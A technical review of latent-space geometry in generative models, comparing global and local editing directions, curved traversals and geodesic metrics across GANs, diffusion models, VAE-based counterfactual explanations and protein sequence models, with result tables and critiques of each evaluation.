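Someone who labels a slider "age" because it made one face look older expects it to age other faces too. This assumes that the slider's axis is a global direction, a fixed vector that has the same effect wherever one adds it. A local direction is computed at a particular code and may need recomputing after a short move. *PolyGandr* (2026), which steers models by adding vectors to their codes, acknowledges that a direction with a clear meaning in one place may lose it elsewhere.

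Two studies of GANs seem to disagree about how much directions vary across a latent space. Wang and Ponce found that the directions that change images most are similar throughout the space. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*, found that StyleGAN2's W space is warped and that moving far along a global direction ruins the images.

### How strongly each direction changes the image

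Wang and Ponce measured small latent steps with LPIPS instead of pixel distance. Their metric, H, is again JᵀJ, but J is the Jacobian of the map from a latent code to the network features that LPIPS compares. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in latent space, and each eigenvalue is the squared rate at which the features change along its eigenvector.

They computed H at 100 to 1,000 random codes in each of several GANs, including BigGAN (which generates 1,000 kinds of object), PGGAN (an early high-resolution face model) and both versions of StyleGAN. The eigenvalues spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude. Each eigenvalue is a squared rate of change, so the features change roughly 300 to 100,000 times faster along the strongest direction than along the weakest.

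Randomly chosen directions hide this difference. A random direction mixes all the eigenvectors, so its squared rate is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. Across random directions in n dimensions, the variance of this average is only 2/(n + 2) times that of the eigenvalues. For BigGAN's 256 dimensions, the standard deviation of the average is about an eleventh of that of the eigenvalues. The sliders for individual coordinates will therefore seem about equally strong, unless training has aligned the coordinate axes with the eigenvectors.

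To test whether the strong directions stay strong elsewhere, Wang and Ponce compared pairs of codes:

1. Compute the eigenvectors of H at one code and order them by eigenvalue.
2. At the other code, measure the squared rate of change along each of these borrowed vectors.
3. Correlate the logarithms of these rates with the logarithms of the second code's own eigenvalues, in the same order.

A correlation near 1 means that, at the second code, the borrowed vectors range from strong to weak much as that code's own eigenvectors do. The table gives the average correlation with and without the logarithms, and the number of directions that account for 99% of the sum of the eigenvalues.

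| Latent space | Dimensions | Directions for 99% | Correlation, log scale | Correlation, linear scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 256 | 10 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| PGGAN, faces | 512 | 57 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| StyleGAN, faces, Z | 512 | 12 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| StyleGAN, faces, W | 512 | 124 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| StyleGAN2, faces, Z | 512 | 7 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| StyleGAN2, faces, W | 512 | 153 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| StyleGAN2, cats, W | 512 | 23 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

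Most of the correlations are lower on the linear scale, where the strongest directions dominate, than on the log scale, where the many weak directions count as much as the few strong ones. People would want sliders for the strong directions, so the log-scale correlation of 0.93 for BigGAN may exaggerate how well those directions carry over from one point in the latent space to another.

The correlation also depends on how widely the eigenvalues vary. If H were the identity matrix everywhere, the space would be uniform, but the correlation would be undefined because all the eigenvalues would be equal. Wang and Ponce warn that the correlation tends to be lower when the eigenvalues vary less. W's eigenvalues vary less than Z's, yet W still has the higher correlation on the log scale, so this bias does not explain W's lead.

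A direction can do different things at two codes even when the metric H is the same at both, because H measures how fast the image changes but not what changes. In the worked example, H is the same at (0, 0) and (0, π/2), but increasing z₂ moves the output in perpendicular directions at the two points.

#### What people saw

Wang and Ponce therefore also asked 185 people, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, about images from four GANs. Each trial showed five random images changing along one latent direction. The participants reported whether they saw a change and how large it was, and rated how similar the five changes were from 1 to 9.

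| Directions | Saw a change | Average size of change | Similarity of the five changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 eigenvectors | 93.5% | 70.3% | 6.72 |
| Random, perpendicular to the top 15 | 89.8% | 66.8% | 6.42 |
| Bottom 10 eigenvectors | 48.5% | 61.5% | 6.12 |

The steps along the top eigenvectors were 5 to 10 times smaller than the others, so the difference in strength is larger than it appears in the table. The study gives weaker evidence about meaning, because the top eigenvectors scored only 0.3 points higher than random directions on similarity, and participants found the two equally easy to describe. Only participants who saw a change gave these two ratings. None of the three groups of directions included unchanged images, so some of the 48.5% may have been guessing.

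A test by Wang and Ponce supports a global metric. They averaged H over many codes and used the average's eigenvectors as axes to search for codes that reproduce given images. For BigGAN and photographs of objects, the LPIPS error fell from 0.189 to 0.162. It also fell in most of their other tests, but rose from 0.027 to 0.045 when they used PGGAN to reproduce images it had generated.

### How the local directions turn

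Choi and colleagues studied the arrangement of codes in W instead of their effect on images. At a given z, the singular value decomposition of the Jacobian of StyleGAN2's mapping network f finds pairs of unit vectors uᵢ in Z and vᵢ in W such that

J_f uᵢ = σᵢvᵢ.

A small step along uᵢ moves w σᵢ times as far along vᵢ. Choi and colleagues call the vectors vᵢ, ordered from the largest σᵢ to the smallest, the Local Basis. They prove that these vectors are also the principal components of a tiny Gaussian cloud of codes around z after it passes through the linear approximation of f. Computing the Local Basis requires no images or labels and takes about 0.05 seconds.

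They compared these directions with two sets of global ones, which are the same for every image. GANSpace finds the principal components of codes sampled from across W. SeFa takes the singular vectors of the first weights applied to w in the image-generating network.

In the main test, Choi and colleagues moved codes up to 12 units through W along each method's first or second direction. At each distance, they calculated the FID of 10,000 images generated from the moved codes. The global directions had fairly low FIDs at short distances, but these rose sharply with distance, and the faces in the printed examples became badly distorted. The local directions had much lower FIDs at long distances, even when followed in a straight line from the starting code.

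FID measures how realistic images are, not whether a direction changes the same property in each one. A direction that hardly changed the image would score very well, and so would one that made one person older and gave another glasses. The result shows that the local directions keep images more realistic over long distances, but we need other evidence to tell whether each direction changes the same property everywhere.

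#### Comparing subspaces

Choi and colleagues then measured how much the local directions turn from one code to another. They took the k strongest directions at each of two codes and compared the subspaces they span, using principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen in their subspace. They then computed two distances between the subspaces, the sine of the largest principal angle and the square root of the sum of the squared angles.

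Local subspaces at two random codes were much further apart than those at two nearby codes, but closer together than random subspaces. The GANSpace subspace was closer to a typical local subspace than local subspaces at two random codes were to each other. The same was true of SeFa's subspace under the second distance but not under the first. The local subspaces therefore have some global alignment, though it is far from complete.

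The nearby codes were only 0.1 apart in Z, while two random codes in 512 dimensions are usually about 32 apart. Directions were still fairly consistent at a separation of 0.5, so they must do most of their turning between 0.5 and 32. The full length of many sliders falls within that range.

### Why both findings can hold

In W, Wang and Ponce measured the map from w to image features, while Choi and colleagues measured the mapping network f, which produces w. A fixed step in W could therefore have much the same effect on most faces even if the region that f's outputs occupy bends and twists through W. Short moves from each starting code would work well, but a long move would leave that region, at a different point for each face. This fits the FIDs of GANSpace and SeFa, which were good at short distances and bad at long ones.

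The metric in Z involves both maps. By the chain rule,

H_Z(z) = J_f(z)ᵀ H_W(f(z)) J_f(z).

H_Z would vary with J_f even if H_W were the same everywhere. The lower log-scale correlations in Z are therefore what we'd expect if f stretches different directions in different places. They don't prove that it does, because H_Z depends mainly on which directions f stretches in Z, while Choi and colleagues compared the resulting directions in W.

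The statistics also differ, and could support opposite conclusions even for the same map. Suppose a space has four perpendicular directions, a, b, c and d. At one code, their eigenvalues are 100, 10, 9.9 and 0.01. At another, the values of b and c are swapped. The log-scale correlation is almost exactly 1, because b and c have nearly the same strength. But the two strongest directions are a and b at the first code and a and c at the second, so the largest principal angle is 90° and its sine is 1, the greatest possible value.

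Wang and Ponce avoided comparing angles because eigenvectors with close eigenvalues easily rotate into each other from one code to the next. This rotation has little effect on the overall strength of the directions. But if one direction turns a head and the other ages it, a slider assigned to "the second-strongest direction" may turn the head at one code and age it at another.

### Recomputing the direction at every step

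Choi and colleagues also propose a curved alternative to a slider, which they call Iterative Curve-Traversal. It divides a path of total length I in W into N pieces:

1. At the starting code z₀, compute the local directions and choose one, vₖ, together with its partner uₖ in Z.
2. Move z₀ along uₖ by I/(Nσₖ) to get z₁. Because f stretches this step by about σₖ, the move in W has length close to I/N.
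3. Compute w₁ = f(z₁), decode it, and find the local directions at the new code.
4. Among these, choose the direction whose inner product with the previous one has the largest absolute value. If the inner product is negative, reverse the new direction.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the path has N pieces. For the other half of the row, start again from z₀ with −vₖ.

Every path through Z stays on the surface that f produces, so staying on it does not show that the chosen directions are good. But this path also had lower FIDs than the global directions, and its images changed more stably over long distances than images along a straight local direction.

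#### Which direction counts as the same one

The label on a curved traversal depends on step 4, which always returns a direction. The algorithm has no threshold for stopping when the match is weak. If the new directions were random perpendicular vectors in 512 dimensions, the best match would typically have an inner product of only 0.14, or an angle of 82°.

Small turns can also add up to a large change in direction. If the direction turns by 10° at every step, each inner product is 0.98, but after nine steps the path may be moving at right angles to its original direction. The rule does not use the images, so it cannot be used to check whether they still show the same property.

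This drift can matter. Choi and colleagues took a global direction for "old" from StyleCLIP, a method that finds latent directions from text. A straight path along it added only wrinkles before the face collapsed. They then used the global direction only to choose the first local direction and applied the usual rule after that. The images stayed realistic, but the faces did not reliably become old. When they compared the local directions with the global one at every step, they got realistic older faces.

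The local geometry was not enough by itself, because the curve needed the fixed reference to stay on its subject. Even with the reference and the total path length fixed at 4, different step sizes from the same face gave different older faces, and random step sizes gave even more variety. This is useful for exploring the many ways of looking old, but it also means that the distance travelled does not determine the image.

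The inner product of two latent vectors is an imperfect test of whether they change an image in the same way. Suppose u turns a head and v has almost no visible effect. Both u and u + v turn the head, but if v is long, the angle between u and u + v is large. Wang and Ponce tested this on directions that other researchers had found in PGGAN. They removed the part of each direction that lay outside the span of the 60 strongest eigenvectors, and the images changed in nearly the same way as before. They suggest that among directions with the same effect, the purest is the one that needs the smallest step.

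#### Choosing a direction by what it preserves

*Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)* (Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues, 2022) defines the path by what should stay constant. For example, a user might want to change a person's hair but keep their identity, which a face-recognition network represents with 512 numbers. Let A_f be JᵀJ for the features to preserve and A_c be JᵀJ for the features to change. The method finds the directions v for which vᵀA_f v is close to zero, then chooses those with the largest vᵀA_c v.

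A straight path along such a direction preserves identity only at first. If the codes for one person form a curved surface, a tangent line moves away from that surface by a distance that grows with the square of the step. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore recompute the permitted directions after every step and project the previous direction onto the subspace they span. In a StyleGAN2 test with five paths from each of 50 faces, this preserved identity better than the straight path while changing the hair by the same amount.

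Projection also avoids the problem of nearly equal eigenvalues. If two permitted directions rotate into each other, the subspace they span stays the same, so the path continues as before. Under Choi and colleagues' rule, the path would have to follow one of the rotated vectors and could turn by up to 45°.

Local calculations can miss a property that changes only after a longer move, a problem that global directions avoid. For example, a small step may cause no measurable change in whether someone wears glasses, so the local gradient is close to zero and noise can obscure it. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that local calculations failed more often than global directions in edits that changed gender. They say that global directions are probably better for properties that are nearly all-or-nothing.

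### Walks that follow a formula

Some curved traversals use a fixed formula for the whole space, so they need no matching between steps. *GAN "Steerability" Without Optimization* (Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli, 2020) derives several from the generator's first layer. In BigGAN, this layer turns part of the code into a 4 by 4 grid of features. Shifting or enlarging the grid has roughly the same effect on the final image.

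Let A be the layer's weights, b its constant terms, and P the matrix that enlarges the grid. The aim is a vector q such that adding q to any code z enlarges its grid:

A(z + q) + b ≈ P(Az + b).

Averaged over random codes with mean zero, the squared error splits into a part that depends on q and a part that does not. Leaving out a weighting that ignores cells at the edge of the grid, the best choice is

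q = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ(P − I)b.

This q depends on b but not on z. The remaining error, the average of ‖(I − P)Az‖², comes from the features that differ between images, and no fixed direction can reduce it. So even the best global direction can be one that is chosen as if every image were the average image.

The Neumann walk adds a diagonal matrix M to account for the differences:

zₙ₊₁ = Mzₙ + q.

The step, (M − I)zₙ + q, now depends on the current code. If the entries of M are all between −1 and 1, the walk converges to (I − M)⁻¹q. For a single coordinate with M = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the endpoint is 2.5, so the first step raises a coordinate that starts at −1 to −0.3 but lowers one that starts at 4 to 3.7. The same zoom can therefore raise a coordinate for one image and lower it for another.

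Two codes moved along a straight slider stay the same distance apart, whereas a Neumann walk draws them together, which removes differences between the original images. In BigGAN, the walk changes only the part of the code that enters the first layer, so the images at the end still differ because of the rest of the code.

#### Great and small circles

A great-circle walk keeps the code's norm constant, like the arc between two codes that White proposed. For a direction v of length 1,

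zₙ = ‖z₀‖·[u cos(nΔ + θ) + v sin(nΔ + θ)],

where u is the unit vector along the part of z₀ perpendicular to v, Δ is the step in radians, and θ sets the starting position. The walk ends at ‖z₀‖v, after which the contribution of v begins to shrink. By then all the other components have fallen to zero. In one example, a zoom along a great circle also moved a dog to the centre, because BigGAN generates small dogs almost anywhere in the picture but large dogs mostly in the middle.

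Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues use a small circle to separate zoom from position. This path changes only v and one reference direction, usually the one with the weakest effect on the first layer. For images of Labradors, the small circle moved the dog sideways by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for three other walks. It also enlarged the dogs slightly less, to an average area of 0.76, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the other walks.

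The small circle achieves this separation but has a short range. If the starting code has component a along v and component r along the reference direction, the component along v can never exceed √(a² + r²). For standard Gaussian codes, this limit averages only 1.25, while a slider might go up to 3.

The choice of reference also determines how the image changes along the walk. When Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues let vertical position change with zoom, the walk centred the object and enlarged it strongly. When they let rotation change instead, the object rotated strongly and grew less. All these walks used the same zoom direction, so the direction alone does not fully describe how the image changes.

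### Learned curves and fields

*On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* (2019) compared straight paths in BigGAN with curves that a small neural network learned. For zoom, the straight path fell short of the target but gave more realistic images than the curves. The paper suggests that constraining paths to be straight suits how the latent space is organised. A learned curve can reach its target by degrading something else in the image, so reaching the target isn't enough to show that the curve follows the property better.

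Later methods learn a direction for every point in the space. *ContraCLIP* (2022) describes one, WarpedGANSpace, which gives each property k a scalar function

fₖ(z) = Σᵢ [exp(−γᵢ‖z − qᵢ‖²) − exp(−γᵢ‖z + qᵢ‖²)]

and moves codes along its gradient. Each term makes a hill centred on qᵢ and a matching hollow centred on −qᵢ, with γᵢ setting their width. With one pair, paths from different starting codes bend towards the top of the same hill. A code on the far side moves in the opposite direction from one that starts in the hollow.

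Training determines what each function represents. WarpedGANSpace adjusts the hills so that another network can easily identify which path produced the images. This favors paths that differ from one another, but a single path could still always change two properties together. ContraCLIP instead matches the image changes to pairs of contrasting sentences, so the user specifies the property in words.

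*Navigating Chemical Space with Latent Flows* (2024) applies a similar idea to molecules. Its update is

zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + ∇φₖ(t − 1, zₜ₋₁),

where a neural network learns the function φₖ. A straight slider is the special case φₖ = v·z, whose gradient is v everywhere. Because φₖ also depends on t, two paths that pass through the same code at different times can leave it in different directions. The code alone then doesn't fix what the next step of the traversal will do.

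#### When the order of edits matters

With straight sliders, adding two units of age and then one of smile gives the same code as adding them in the other order. With curved paths, the order can matter. For example, in a plane, moving one unit to the right and then turning 30° about the origin leads to a different point than turning first and then moving.

*Deep Curvilinear Editing* (2022) learns vector fields that commute, so the order of edits makes no difference. For example, moving one unit away from the origin and turning 30° about it lead to the same point in either order, even though the direction of the turning movement depends on the position. Independent fields that commute can serve as curved coordinates, at least locally, so each code has a definite value of each property relative to a starting code.

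Commuting fields give a stronger reason to call a curve one dimension than a high inner product between neighbouring steps does. But commuting is a condition on the geometry alone. Fields that mix age with smile could also commute, so naming each field requires other information.

### Directions in diffusion models

In a diffusion model, the effect of a direction may depend on the stage of denoising as well as the image. *SCALEX* (2025) notes that some editing methods recompute their changes at every stage, so they yield no reusable vector. *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) instead calculates directions from the model's weights alone. In a model of faces, these directions correspond to properties such as age, gender and smile. The paper calls them independent of the sample because the calculation uses no samples, but this doesn't guarantee that a direction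 has the same effect on every sample.

Other methods return to local directions. At each of 64 steps, *GeoEdit* (2026) estimates the directions tangent to the data manifold around an image, moves along them, and then adds and removes noise in five short rounds to bring the result back towards the manifold. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) turns controls discovered in a separate semantic space into local moves through the diffusion model's internal features. Each control supplies a fixed reference for its property, as the global direction for "old" did in StyleGAN2.

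Agreement with an outside space, such as CLIP's, also has limits. Across 700 straight paths through the text code, *ELROND* found the same bending in CLIP's features as on the path between "Person" and "Old person". Equal steps in the text code were unequal in CLIP. Under a rule that matches directions by angle, two steps could therefore count as similar in the text code but different in CLIP.

*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tests straightness more directly in FLUX.1. For visual concepts whose values have a natural order, it fits a curve to the transitions between every pair of values. The steering vector varies with position along the curve, which is given by a single number. A straight direction is a special case of this curve, so the gap between the curved and straight fits measures how far the concept departs from a line. The curve did better in three configurations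 of the model, including on values left out of the fitting, and its advantage was largest for the concepts whose paths bent most.

Here, movement stays on the same dimension as long as it follows the order of the concept's values, so the steering vector can change direction while the label stays the same. This requires knowing the concept and the order of its values beforehand. A person exploring an unlabelled coordinate knows neither, and must judge from the images whether the path still varies the same concept after it turns.

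## Does a geodesic show a more meaningful change than a straight path?

A geodesic is the path between two points that changes the output as little as possible, and finding it requires no labels. If neither of two faces wears glasses, a path that adds glasses and then removes them is longer than an otherwise similar path without them. The geodesic will therefore leave glasses out, provided that the measured output distance increases when glasses appear and that the generator can produce a path without them. A straight line in latent space need not minimize change in the output, so a feature missing from both ends can appear in the middle.

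A geodesic also changes the output at an even pace, which is an advantage over taking equal steps in latent space. But this is not a reason to curve the path, because a straight path can be evenly paced too, by decoding many codes along it, measuring the distances between the outputs, and keeping the frames that are equally far apart.

Unlike straight lines, geodesics are also independent of the latent coordinates. For the same reason, a geodesic can't show what coordinate 7 does.

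### What each distance counts as a change

Pixel distance adds up squared differences in brightness, wherever they occur. On a scale from 0 to 1, darkening a whole picture by 0.05 counts as much as changing 1% of the pixels by 0.5, which might be enough to add a pair of glasses. Sliding a small object across a plain background also makes a longer path, measured by pixel distance, than fading it out in one place and fading it in at another.

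Laine (2018), in *Feature-Based Metrics for Exploring the Latent Space of Generative Models*, argued that pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two images have similar content, and got much more sensible interpolations by comparing network features. Let h be the network that computes the features, and let J_h and J_g be the Jacobians of h and the generator. By the chain rule, a small latent step δ changes the features by J_hJ_gδ, so the metric becomes

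G(z) = J_gᵀ A J_g, with A = J_hᵀJ_h.

The length of a change is measured through h, so even an obvious change has zero length if it leaves the output of h unchanged, and a faint change has a large length if h magnifies it. In the worked example, comparing outputs by angle and by the logarithm of their radius would make G the identity matrix. The straight latent line would then be the geodesic, and the path that turns a forty-year-old's head would not pass through younger faces.

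For a VAE whose decoder also predicts a standard deviation σ for each pixel, Michelis and Becker derive

G(z) = J_μᵀ A J_μ + J_σᵀ diag(A) J_σ.

The second term keeps only the diagonal of A, because the noise in different pixels is independent and the products between pixels average to zero.

Their path that passed through fewer digits used probabilities from logistic regression, a simple classifier.

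Measured in the classifier's probabilities, a path from certainty about one digit to certainty about another has a length of at least √2, or about 1.41. Passing through an image that the classifier is certain is a third digit doubles this minimum, which explains why the geodesic skipped the other digits. Where the classifier is already certain, though, its probabilities hardly change, so the slant and thickness of the strokes can vary while adding almost no length.

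Spacing the frames evenly in class probability also gives a poor sample of how people write digits. If the probability of the first digit falls from 1 to 0 in ten equal steps, the classifier is at most 90% sure of the digit in nine of the eleven frames. Such a row is still useful for studying the boundary between two digits.

Density-based metrics instead assign shorter lengths to paths through typical images, regardless of what changes along the way. None of these distances is right for every purpose, so we need evidence from tasks where we can measure the consequences of a meaningful change.

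### Changing a classifier's answer

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that a classifier labels differently. For someone predicted to have a low income, it might be a similar record with more years of education. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, looked for such records by moving through a VAE's latent space.

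The usual method follows the gradient of a loss ℓ, which measures how far the classifier is from the desired answer. Pegios and colleagues corrected the gradient with the pullback metric:

z′ = z − η r/‖r‖, with r = G(z)⁻¹∇ℓ(z).

Here η is the step length. The inverse of G reduces movement in directions where the decoded record or the decoder's uncertainty changes quickly. The path follows steepest descent under the metric, so it is generally not a geodesic, but it tests whether the same geometry helps.

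The experiments used two datasets. One had about 49,000 census records with 13 features, and the classifier predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other had about 116,000 credit records with 10 features, and the classifier predicted financial distress. The VAE for each dataset had five latent coordinates. The table compares the ordinary gradient with the corrected one, without a penalty for moving far from the original record.

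| Records | Steps | Gradient | Distance to nearest training record | Total change from original | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 50 | ordinary | 0.20 | 2.97 | 99% |
| Census | 50 | corrected | 0.04 | 1.00 | 70% |
| Census | 100 | ordinary | 0.33 | 3.37 | 99% |
| Census | 100 | corrected | 0.06 | 1.44 | 96% |
| Credit | 100 | ordinary | 0.026 | 1.79 | 100% |
| Credit | 100 | corrected | 0.021 | 1.52 | 92% |

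The results after 50 steps exaggerate the gain. Pegios and colleagues measured the change from the original only for successful counterfactuals, and the corrected gradient had succeeded on 70% of the census records, probably the easier ones. By 100 steps the success rates were similar, but steps along the ordinary gradient had continued long after most answers had changed.

A fairer baseline adds a penalty for moving away from the original record and stops after 50 steps. On the census data, this baseline changed 99% of the answers with a total change of 1.60, slightly more than the corrected gradient's 1.44 after 100 steps. Its records were twice as far from the training data as the corrected gradient's, at 0.12. On the credit data, the baseline did better than the corrected gradient on two of the three measures, with a total change of 1.31 and a success rate of 97%. The geometry therefore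 kept the census records realistic, but it didn't consistently find the smallest change. Some of the realism probably comes from the decoder's variance term, which penalizes moving away from the encoded data.

The counterfactuals also changed many features, an average of 6.02 of the 13 in the census data after 100 steps with the corrected gradient. Six of those 13 features are continuous, and a VAE rarely reproduces a continuous value exactly, so the typical record probably had changes in all six and in none of the yes-or-no features. In the credit data, Pegios and colleagues marked only age as unchangeable, but about 96% of the corrected counterfactuals changed it. Many of these changes may be tiny, but the metric has no term to prevent large ones.

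A second version of the method measured changes in the classifier's last-layer features instead of in the record's values. It performed about as well on the census data. On the credit data, it had to move further from the original to reach the same confidence.

### How a short path can become adversarial

A photograph can be changed so slightly that people hardly notice, yet a classifier changes its answer. The altered photograph, called an adversarial example, fits the definition of a counterfactual, but it doesn't show people which visible features matter.

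Minimising pixel distance favours faint patterns over visible changes. Suppose a visible change has to move the pixels by 10 units to raise a classifier's score by the required amount, while a faint pattern has to move them by only 1. If the two changes are perpendicular and their effects on the score add up, the faint pattern produces 99% of the rise in the shortest combination.

Features from an ordinary classifier don't solve the problem, because they respond to faint patterns too. A flexible generator can add a pattern that cancels a visible jump's effect on the features, so the path counts as short even though a viewer sees the jump. Staying on the generator's surface doesn't prevent this, since some adversarial examples lie on it. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* reports fading and shifts in lighting along interpolations based on ordinary features, and notes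 that Laine had found similar faults.

The paper therefore takes features from several layers of a ResNet-50, an image classifier, that had been trained to resist adversarial changes. Faint patterns hardly move these features, so they can't cancel a visible jump. The paper describes the resulting metric as one that penalises brittle directions. But if a faint pattern hardly moves the features, it is also short under the metric, and a path could still end in an adversarial example. The choice of endpoint probably matters at least as much:

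1. Encode the input and a real image from the target class, and join the two codes with a straight line.
2. Keep both ends fixed and adjust the points between them to minimise the path's energy in the robust features.
3. Release the far end and minimise the energy plus a classification loss, whose weight gradually increases.
4. At intervals, find the points on the path that the classifier already assigns to the target class. Make the one closest to the input the new end, add points to restore the original number, and continue.

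The far end of the path begins as a real image of the target class, so the classifier usually gives the desired answer before optimisation starts. The optimiser therefore rarely has to add a faint pattern to get that answer.

The paper tested this on photographs of animals, faces and plant leaves, with classifiers based on VGG-19. Its baselines were the two methods of Pegios and colleagues and two that use ordinary latent gradients, REVISE and VSGD. REVISE penalises pixel distance from the input, while VSGD has no distance penalty. The table shows the results for animals. Lower is better in every column but the last.

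| Method | FID | FID with robust features | LPIPS | Robust feature distance | Pixel distance | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 18.5 | 50.1 | 0.85 | 2.70 | 0.73 | 98% |
| VSGD | 23.5 | 46.7 | 0.93 | 2.90 | 1.49 | 92% |
| Corrected gradient | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.61 | 1.85 | 1.32 | 96% |
| Corrected gradient, classifier features | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.59 | 1.75 | 1.45 | 94% |
| Robust geodesic | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 1.14 | 95% |

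The robust geodesic's counterfactuals were the most realistic and, by LPIPS, the most similar to the input. Its lead depended heavily on the measure. Its distance from the input was 82% smaller than the best baseline's in robust features, but only 18% smaller in the features of an ordinary VGG-16. The robust network used for scoring was not the one that guided the path, but both had been trained to resist adversarial changes. REVISE, which minimises pixel distance, did best on that measure.

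A separate alignment score shows the same dependence. Each of the three methods with a curved metric matched the geometry of its own metric better than the other two geometries tested. The methods also differ in how they search, since the baselines take local steps from the input, while the new method starts with a real image of the target class and optimises a whole path. The table therefore can't separate the effect of following a geodesic from those of the robust features and the starting point.

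Evidence from artistic portraits is more mixed. *Stylization as Geodesic Navigation on Diffusion Manifolds* blends the code of a photograph with that of a painting, then moves the resulting point so that the diffusion model's hidden features come closer to a weighted average of the two images' features. The paper doesn't claim to find a complete geodesic. Removing the blending step worsened LPIPS from 0.312 to 0.365 but preserved the person's identity better, reducing the loss measured with a face-recognition network from 0.142 to 0.125. This test removed the blend and its geometric correction together, so it doesn't show whether the corrected blend was better than a straight one.

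### Comparing paths with evolution

The image tests evaluate one network using the features of another. Proteins offer a standard from outside the model, because biologists can estimate how members of a protein family are related. In *What is a meaningful representation of protein sequences?*, Detlefsen, Hauberg and Boomsma (2020) studied β-lactamases, enzymes that make bacteria resistant to some antibiotics. They aligned the sequences so that corresponding positions matched across the family, and trained a VAE with two latent coordinates.

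The encoded proteins formed a star whose arms roughly matched the main groups of bacteria. For 200 of the proteins, Detlefsen and colleagues estimated a phylogenetic tree, which shows how the sequences descended from common ancestors. They then reconstructed the ancestral sequences and encoded those too. A few groups were split between opposite sides of the star, but the tree mostly followed its shape, whereas a straight line between two arms would cut across empty space.

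Their output distance compares one-hot sequences, in which each position has a 1 for the amino acid present and zeros for all the others. The squared distance between two sequences is twice the number of positions where they differ. The decoder returns probabilities, so the method averages over the sequences the decoder might produce. When the decoder is unsure, two sequences drawn from the same code tend to differ, so the shortest paths avoid such codes.

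Most geodesics ran along the arms of the star, resembling the branches of the tree. In a sample of 500 distances, geodesic length correlated better with distance on the tree than straight-line distance in latent space did, especially for short and medium distances. Geodesic length was also more stable across five trainings of the same model, with an average spread in normalised distances of 0.11, compared with 0.23 for straight lines.

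The tree is only a partly independent standard, because it was estimated from the same kind of sequence differences that the metric counts. Detlefsen and colleagues found that geodesic length approximated the average number of differences between decoded sequences reasonably well, and that simpler measure needs no path. Geodesic lengths should therefore agree somewhat with the tree even if the intermediate sequences were meaningless.

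They also followed a path between members of two subclasses, A1 and A2. Along the geodesic, the preferred amino acids changed at several positions. For example, a cysteine disappeared at position 77, and asparagine changed to aspartic acid at position 136. Most of the changes matched known differences between the subclasses. The straight path produced little more than a gradual blend of the probabilities at its two ends.

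The known differences don't favour the geodesic, though, because the team found these positions by comparing the endpoints, which both paths share. The geodesic adds an order in which the changes happen, but the team had no historical record to check it against. *Learning Deep Phylogeny Through Epistasis-Aware Geometry* (2026) instead trains a VAE to make latent distance follow the divergence between sequences, so the agreement with evolution doesn't depend on the generator's geometry alone.

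### Changes that go only one way

Evolution, plant growth and many diseases have a direction in time, but a pullback metric gives a path the same length in both directions. Blanchard and Allassonnière (2026), in *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration*, add a term that depends on direction. The length of a small step v becomes

F(z, v) = √(vᵀG(z)v) + ω(z)·v.

If a step has length 1 under G and the second term is −0.4, the forward step has length 0.6 and the same step backwards has length 1.4. A limit on the size of ω keeps every length positive. A small network learns ω from labelled images by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours to find which come later in the process.

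They tested this on simulated head scans, where the area of a dark ellipse represented tumour size, and on photographs of growing komatsuna plants, where they measured leaf area. Both VAEs had 64 latent coordinates. For each interpolation from a smaller area to a larger one, they calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the area increases at every frame and averages 0 if the order is random. They also compared the generated images with real ones using the Fréchet wavelet distance, where lower is better.

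| Metric without the directional term | Scans, tau | Scans, image distance | Plants, tau | Plants, image distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, a straight line | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 4.67 |
| Based on nearby codes | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 4.02 |
| The same with learned weights | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 4.28 |
| Based on the encoder's covariances | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 3.76 |
| Approximate pullback | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 6.07 |

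Along straight lines, the area increased almost steadily in both data sets. The three metrics that draw paths towards encoded data gave more realistic images, but in most cases the area changed much less steadily. Blanchard and Allassonnière suggest that the VAE's Gaussian prior makes the occupied part of the latent space roughly convex, which suits straight lines. The last row only approximates the usual pullback metric, because computing geodesics under the full version needed more memory than they had.

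Adding the directional term usually made little difference to interpolation. If ω is the gradient of a function ψ, the term adds the same length, ψ(z₁) − ψ(z₀), to every path from code z₀ to code z₁, just as every route between two points on a mountain has the same net gain in height. The shortest path therefore stays the same.

Direction mattered much more when the path had only a starting point. Without ω, tau was close to zero on average, while with ω it was close to 1 for four of the five metrics in both data sets. But the paths without ω started in random directions, while those with it started almost exactly along the direction learned from the labels. Adding ω gave a tau of 1.0 even with a flat base metric, so the labels made the paths meaningful here, and curvature was not needed.

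### What the shortest path leaves out

A short path can still misrepresent cause and effect. Suppose people with higher incomes in the census data also work longer hours. A path to a higher predicted income that stays near the data will tend to increase the hours, whether or not working longer raises anyone's income. Neither the decoder nor the classifier contains the information needed to determine whether it does.

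A short path can also pass through atypical outputs, as the chord across the empty ring did. Density-based metrics reduce this risk, but the scan results show that more typical images don't guarantee a more orderly change.

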